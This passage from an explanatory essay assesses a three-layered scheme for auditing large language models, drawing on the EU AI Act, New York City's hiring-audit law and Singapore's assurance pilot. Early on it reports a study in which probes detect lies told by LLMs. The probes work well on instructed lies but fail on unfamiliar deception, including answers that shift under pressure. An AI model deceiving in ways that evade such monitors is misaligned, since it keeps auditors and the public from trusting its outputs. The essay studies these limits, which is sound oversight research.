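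- Access: the probe saw only the model's output, or also the scores behind it, or also some of the hidden layers, where the model carries out its intermediate computations.
- Data: the probe received more or fewer queries and responses.
- Computing power: the probe itself had more or fewer parameters.

They ran each combination 64 times. For two of the three tasks, they measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In lie detection, this is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

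| Audit task | Models audited | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03; more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough |
| Detect whether a developer has passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC was about 0.50 with predictions alone; raw scores added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05 |
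| Detect whether an LLM's reply is a lie | Four LLMs with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to AUROC on average; each further layer added 0.01 or less |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs. In the second task, the developer chose a plausible but false response, and its mismatch with the query was visible only in the model's internals.

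In lie detection, probes with access to one hidden layer did better on average than probes with none, even with far less data. With one hidden layer, they reached an average AUROC of 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. With no hidden layers, they reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. The pattern varied between models. For Mistral's model, more data could make up for missing hidden layers, and deeper layers continued to help.

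The probes were trained on cases in which the model was instructed to deceive, and they did much worse on other kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on instructed lies but only 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, the model chose a different answer under pressure than it did in neutral conditions. On these lies, the probes for two models did no better than chance. More data or access sometimes made the results worse, possibly because the probes became too specialised.

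These findings are a reason not to set a fixed access level for each layer. An auditor may be able to estimate a fairness gap well from the model's outputs, given enough queries, but needs to see inside the model to look for manipulated responses. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the access, data and computing power for each audit objective. Because of the poor transfer, even an auditor with extensive access cannot assure the public that it would catch an unfamiliar form of deception.

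The experiment is a limited guide to policy. Two of the tasks used very small models, and real auditors rarely have thousands of examples with known answers. Better methods might also achieve more with the same resources. The experiment did not cover access to a model's parameters or training data, so it did not test the paper's call for such access.

### European rules for general-purpose models

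In 2023, Mökander and colleagues complained that the draft EU AI Act had checks resembling application audits but nothing like governance or model audits. The final Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, inform downstream developers about its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to belong to this category.

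The Act therefore requires much of what a model audit would produce, but it generally lets providers do the evaluation themselves. The voluntary code of practice of July 2025 goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to define who in the company is responsible for these risks. The Act and the code address the complaint about model audits better than the one about governance audits, since neither generally requires an outsider to audit how the company is run.

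### When to audit a model that keeps changing

The 2023 paper places the model audit after initial training and favours benchmarks designed for models at that stage. Later training can change the properties the audit measures. TruthfulQA's creators found that chat models, which have had further training, did substantially better than base models of similar general capability. An audit of the base model would have misled downstream developers who were about to use the chat model. It is better to audit the version intended for release and use earlier tests to warn the provider of problems.

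Even that version may soon be out of date. Anthropic's two system cards of September 2026 appeared three weeks apart. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, from an early snapshot of the model, and published them on 9 November. Releases can also share a model but differ in their safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do. One test of the model's underlying capabilities can serve for both, but a test of what users can get it to do has to cover each version.

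Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar acknowledged in 2024 that any static auditing procedure risks becoming obsolete. A provider could commission a full audit for each new model and a shorter one for updates, but someone would have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new audit. If the provider makes that decision alone, it controls how often outsiders examine its models.

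## Application audits and how the three layers feed one another

Application audits examine products built on an LLM, such as a medical chatbot or a tool that screens job applicants. Mökander and colleagues assign this layer the risks that depend most on context, mainly discrimination and harm from human–computer interaction. The same expression can be acceptable in one setting and harmful in another, and removing "toxic" language from a model can suppress texts written by or about marginalised groups. An auditor who knows a product's users can judge such cases better than one who examines only the model.

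### Checking purpose and effects

An application audit has two parts. In the functionality audit, the auditor checks that the product's purpose is lawful and ethical. If it isn't, the product should not go on the market, however well the model performs. The auditor also checks that the product fits the uses the provider intended for the model and allows for the model's known weaknesses. This should catch developers who overstate what their product can do.

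An impact audit examines only a product's effects on people and the natural environment, not its purpose or design. Before deployment, auditors can test the product in a sandbox, a controlled imitation of its real setting, or reason through plausible scenarios. After deployment, they can compare samples of its output with relevant standards, or use software that alerts them when the output goes outside set limits. Interviews with users can reveal harms that quantitative measures don't capture. If the effects are unacceptable, the developer must redesign or withdraw the product.

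Effects are harder to establish than purposes because they change as people adapt to a product and because some harms result from long causal chains. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar note that researchers have struggled to determine whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms cause polarisation. An impact audit is therefore more reliable for direct effects, such as a rejected job application, than for changes in society.

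### Access, publication and selection

Application auditors usually need only a low level of access, mainly to the product's outputs and public information. Mökander and colleagues want the results to be public, at least in summary. Public registries would give companies a reason to correct faults and help regulators enforce the law. An audit can also form the basis for certification, but certification requires standards fixed in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. An auditor can report a product's effects without any rule on what counts as a pass.

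Every provider would have to undergo governance and model audits, but only some applications would be audited. The paper does not explain why. One likely reason is that there are many downstream developers, which is also its reason for exempting them from governance audits. Another is that a spelling checker needs much less scrutiny than a hiring tool. The paper sets no threshold for deciding which products qualify, and it ends with the broader recommendation that providers make access to their models conditional on an application audit. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar accept that a provider who did this might lose some customers.

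### Would it be enough to audit applications?

Several of the paper's concessions support the view that auditing applications would be enough. Mökander and colleagues accept that examining a model alone reveals little about unjust discrimination. The construct validity of model benchmarks is often doubtful, whereas an audit of a hiring tool can measure actual outcomes, such as selection rates. Employment and medical devices also already have laws and regulators who know those fields. Auditors would also avoid spending effort on uses of a model that nobody ever builds.

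Mökander and colleagues reply that some risks are best handled by the model's provider. The strongest argument for this is practical. An employer who discovers that a tool disadvantages one group can stop using it, but cannot correct the model's training data, and other employers will run into the same fault. Many harms are easiest to measure at the application level, as the objection holds, but that does not mean they are easiest to repair there.

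### New York City's hiring law

New York City has in effect tried auditing only applications. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. These duties fall on employers, although most lease the tools from vendors. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes, the law covers tools derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics, so the evidence from New York is not specific to LLMs.

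The central measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though not as proof of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum.

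In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. We can't tell from these counts how many employers broke the law, because an employer can decide that its tool does not influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Outsiders cannot distinguish such an employer from one that uses no tool or one that ignores its duty, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers who answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

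Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8. Selective publication may be part of the reason. In a companion study, several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a motive to withhold a low ratio, because publishing it could help someone sue them for discrimination.

A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more signs of unequal treatment. It collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, since each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

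The published ratios may be misleading, because 83% of the audits lacked information on race or sex for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing information belonged to the group in question, though they considered this unlikely. If those applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some audits also contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some of these the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random.

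These results weaken the claim that low access is enough. Auditors can calculate a ratio from outputs only if they also know which groups the applicants belong to, and finding the cause of a disparity may require the vendor's data. Wright and colleagues report that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's system and training data. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm and whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

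Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The agency has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the audits that the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law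 No. 25* (2026).

Local Law 144 supports the argument for involving vendors, but it does not show that governance and model audits would have made the law effective, because letting employers declare themselves exempt would undermine an audit at any layer.

### Singapore's pilot

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran a voluntary programme called the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI products with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers concluded that suitable test data rarely exist ready-made for a particular product, and that testing only the final outputs may not be enough, since testers could learn more by also examining intermediate steps inside the product. This is another reason to doubt that low access is always sufficient. But the participants were volunteers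 working with chosen testers, so the pilot cannot show how an audit of a reluctant company would go.

### How findings travel between the layers

Mökander and colleagues say the three audits provide effective assurance only when someone coordinates them. Different organisations may carry them out, because governance auditors need to understand companies, model auditors need technical skill and application auditors need to know the product's field. The reports auditors exchange become more important as the number of auditors grows. Existing institutions could do some of the work. For example, regulators could add an application audit to the tests medical devices already undergo.

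A hypothetical hiring assistant illustrates how the three layers are linked. A developer builds it on a provider's LLM to read CVs and recommend applicants for interview.

The provider's licence permits this use as long as a person makes the final decision. A governance auditor confirms that the provider has defined the model's permitted and prohibited uses. A model auditor finds that the model often misses relevant experience in CVs with long career breaks, and the provider passes this finding to the developer.

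The application auditor starts with the functionality audit, which checks whether the assistant is lawful, whether it complies with the licence, and whether the developer has allowed for the weakness with career breaks. The impact audit then covers 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The assistant recommends 400 from group A and 280 from group B, so the selection rates are 40% and 28%. The impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70, below the four-fifths mark. Because the auditor has the model report, they can easily check one possible cause, which is that career breaks are more common in group B.

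Missing data on fewer than 5% of the applicants could determine whether the assistant falls above or below the mark. Suppose there were another 100 applicants whose group nobody had recorded. By the method Gerchick and colleagues used, group B's selection rate would lie between 280 ÷ 1,100 and (280 + 100) ÷ 1,100, or about 25% and 35%. With group A's rate held at 40%, the ratio could be from 0.64 to 0.86.

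The output logs then go back to the provider, who can retrain the model, revise its documentation or restrict the licence. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks that the provider has a procedure for using such logs and has followed it. The chain can break at any of these points:

| Who withholds what | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The provider does not disclose its permitted uses | The application auditor cannot check whether the assistant fits them |
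| The provider keeps the model audit private | The auditor still finds the ratio of 0.70 but has to guess at the cause, and other developers may repeat the mistake |
| The developer keeps the logs | The provider cannot correct the model or warn its other customers |
| The provider hides what it did with the logs | The governance auditor can confirm that a procedure exists but not that anyone uses it |

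The third break is the most likely, judging by the New York employers who paid for audits and did not post them. A developer may also have a legitimate reason to withhold logs of job applications, since they contain personal information. The paper acknowledges that its plan depends on people at each level who want good governance or have incentives to provide it. The plan relies mainly on the provider's power to refuse access to developers who do not cooperate. The provider faces no comparable pressure to share its own findings unless the law requires it.

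### Are the three audits "jointly sufficient"?

Mökander and colleagues describe their audits as "jointly sufficient" to identify the risks of LLMs, and in the appendix they expand this to "the full range of risks". Yet they concede that the audits miss some risks, such as translators and copywriters losing work. They argue that this loss of work is not necessarily a fault in the technology, and that building less capable models would sacrifice economic and social benefits. They treat the speed of change and the distribution of the gains as matters for political reform.

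One way to reconcile the two statements is to separate identifying a risk from addressing it. An impact auditor might notice that a translation product was replacing translators, even though no audit could decide how to compensate them. But job losses usually result from many products together, so an auditor who examines only one may see no significant effect. The energy used to train a model raises a similar problem, because every product built on the model shares it. Impact audits cover the environment, but neither the three governance tasks nor the four model characteristics include energy use.

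The appendix states the claim too strongly. It would be more defensible to say that the audits cover the main stages at which a company's decisions about an LLM create risk. Mökander et al. come close to this when they say the layers cover a large enough part of a model's life while remaining practical.

Audits cannot guarantee safety even from the risks they can address, because people who misuse a model need to find only one weakness that its defenders have not guarded against.

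The plan also depends on how the industry is organised. Governance audits are practical while only a few companies can train and distribute LLMs. If many can, or if companies release models openly, there will be far more to audit. Users can retrain open models and upload new versions, so it is unclear which version to audit and when. A provider that has released a model openly also can no longer make access conditional on an audit. With personalisation, one model may have many user-specific versions, and a standard model audit may not describe any of them well.

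### Who has taken up the approach

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence of expert support. The survey asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, and 51 responded. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Practice | Mean rating | Answers | Strongly agreed |
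|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 51 | 84.3% |
| Third-party governance audits | 1.34 | 37, including two "I don't know" answers left out of the mean | 45.9% |

The average score for all 50 statements was 1.39, so governance audits had about as much support as a typical statement. Schuett and colleagues suggest that governance audits scored lower than model audits because fewer people know about them. None of the statements were about application audits.

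The survey is weak evidence for the three-layered approach itself. Schuett, one of the survey's researchers, had co-written the 2023 paper, and the researchers acknowledge that their selection probably favoured experts they knew. They also suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement. A person can support outside audits in general and still object to a particular plan for access or payment.

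The clearest reuse of the whole design is a 2024 chapter in which Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar apply the three layers to generative AI, including systems that produce images and audio. They add deepfake pornography as an example of malicious use and extend the information security check to image models, from which attackers can recover memorised training images. They also warn that fixed procedures go out of date, especially for systems that act with great autonomy in changing surroundings, because their failures are hard to predict. The chapter develops the design without testing it, and it is not independent adoption because Mökander worked on both publications.

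*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who have published audits under New York City's Local Law 144, adds governance and risk assessment to the required analysis of selection rates, because they consider a purely mathematical view of bias insufficient. Like the 2023 paper, the framework combines organisational and technical checks, but it puts them all into one audit of a hiring tool, whereas Mökander and colleagues divide them among separate audits of the provider, the model and the product. The similarity does not show that the practitioners took the idea from the 2023 paper. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, so the paper cannot have influenced the law.
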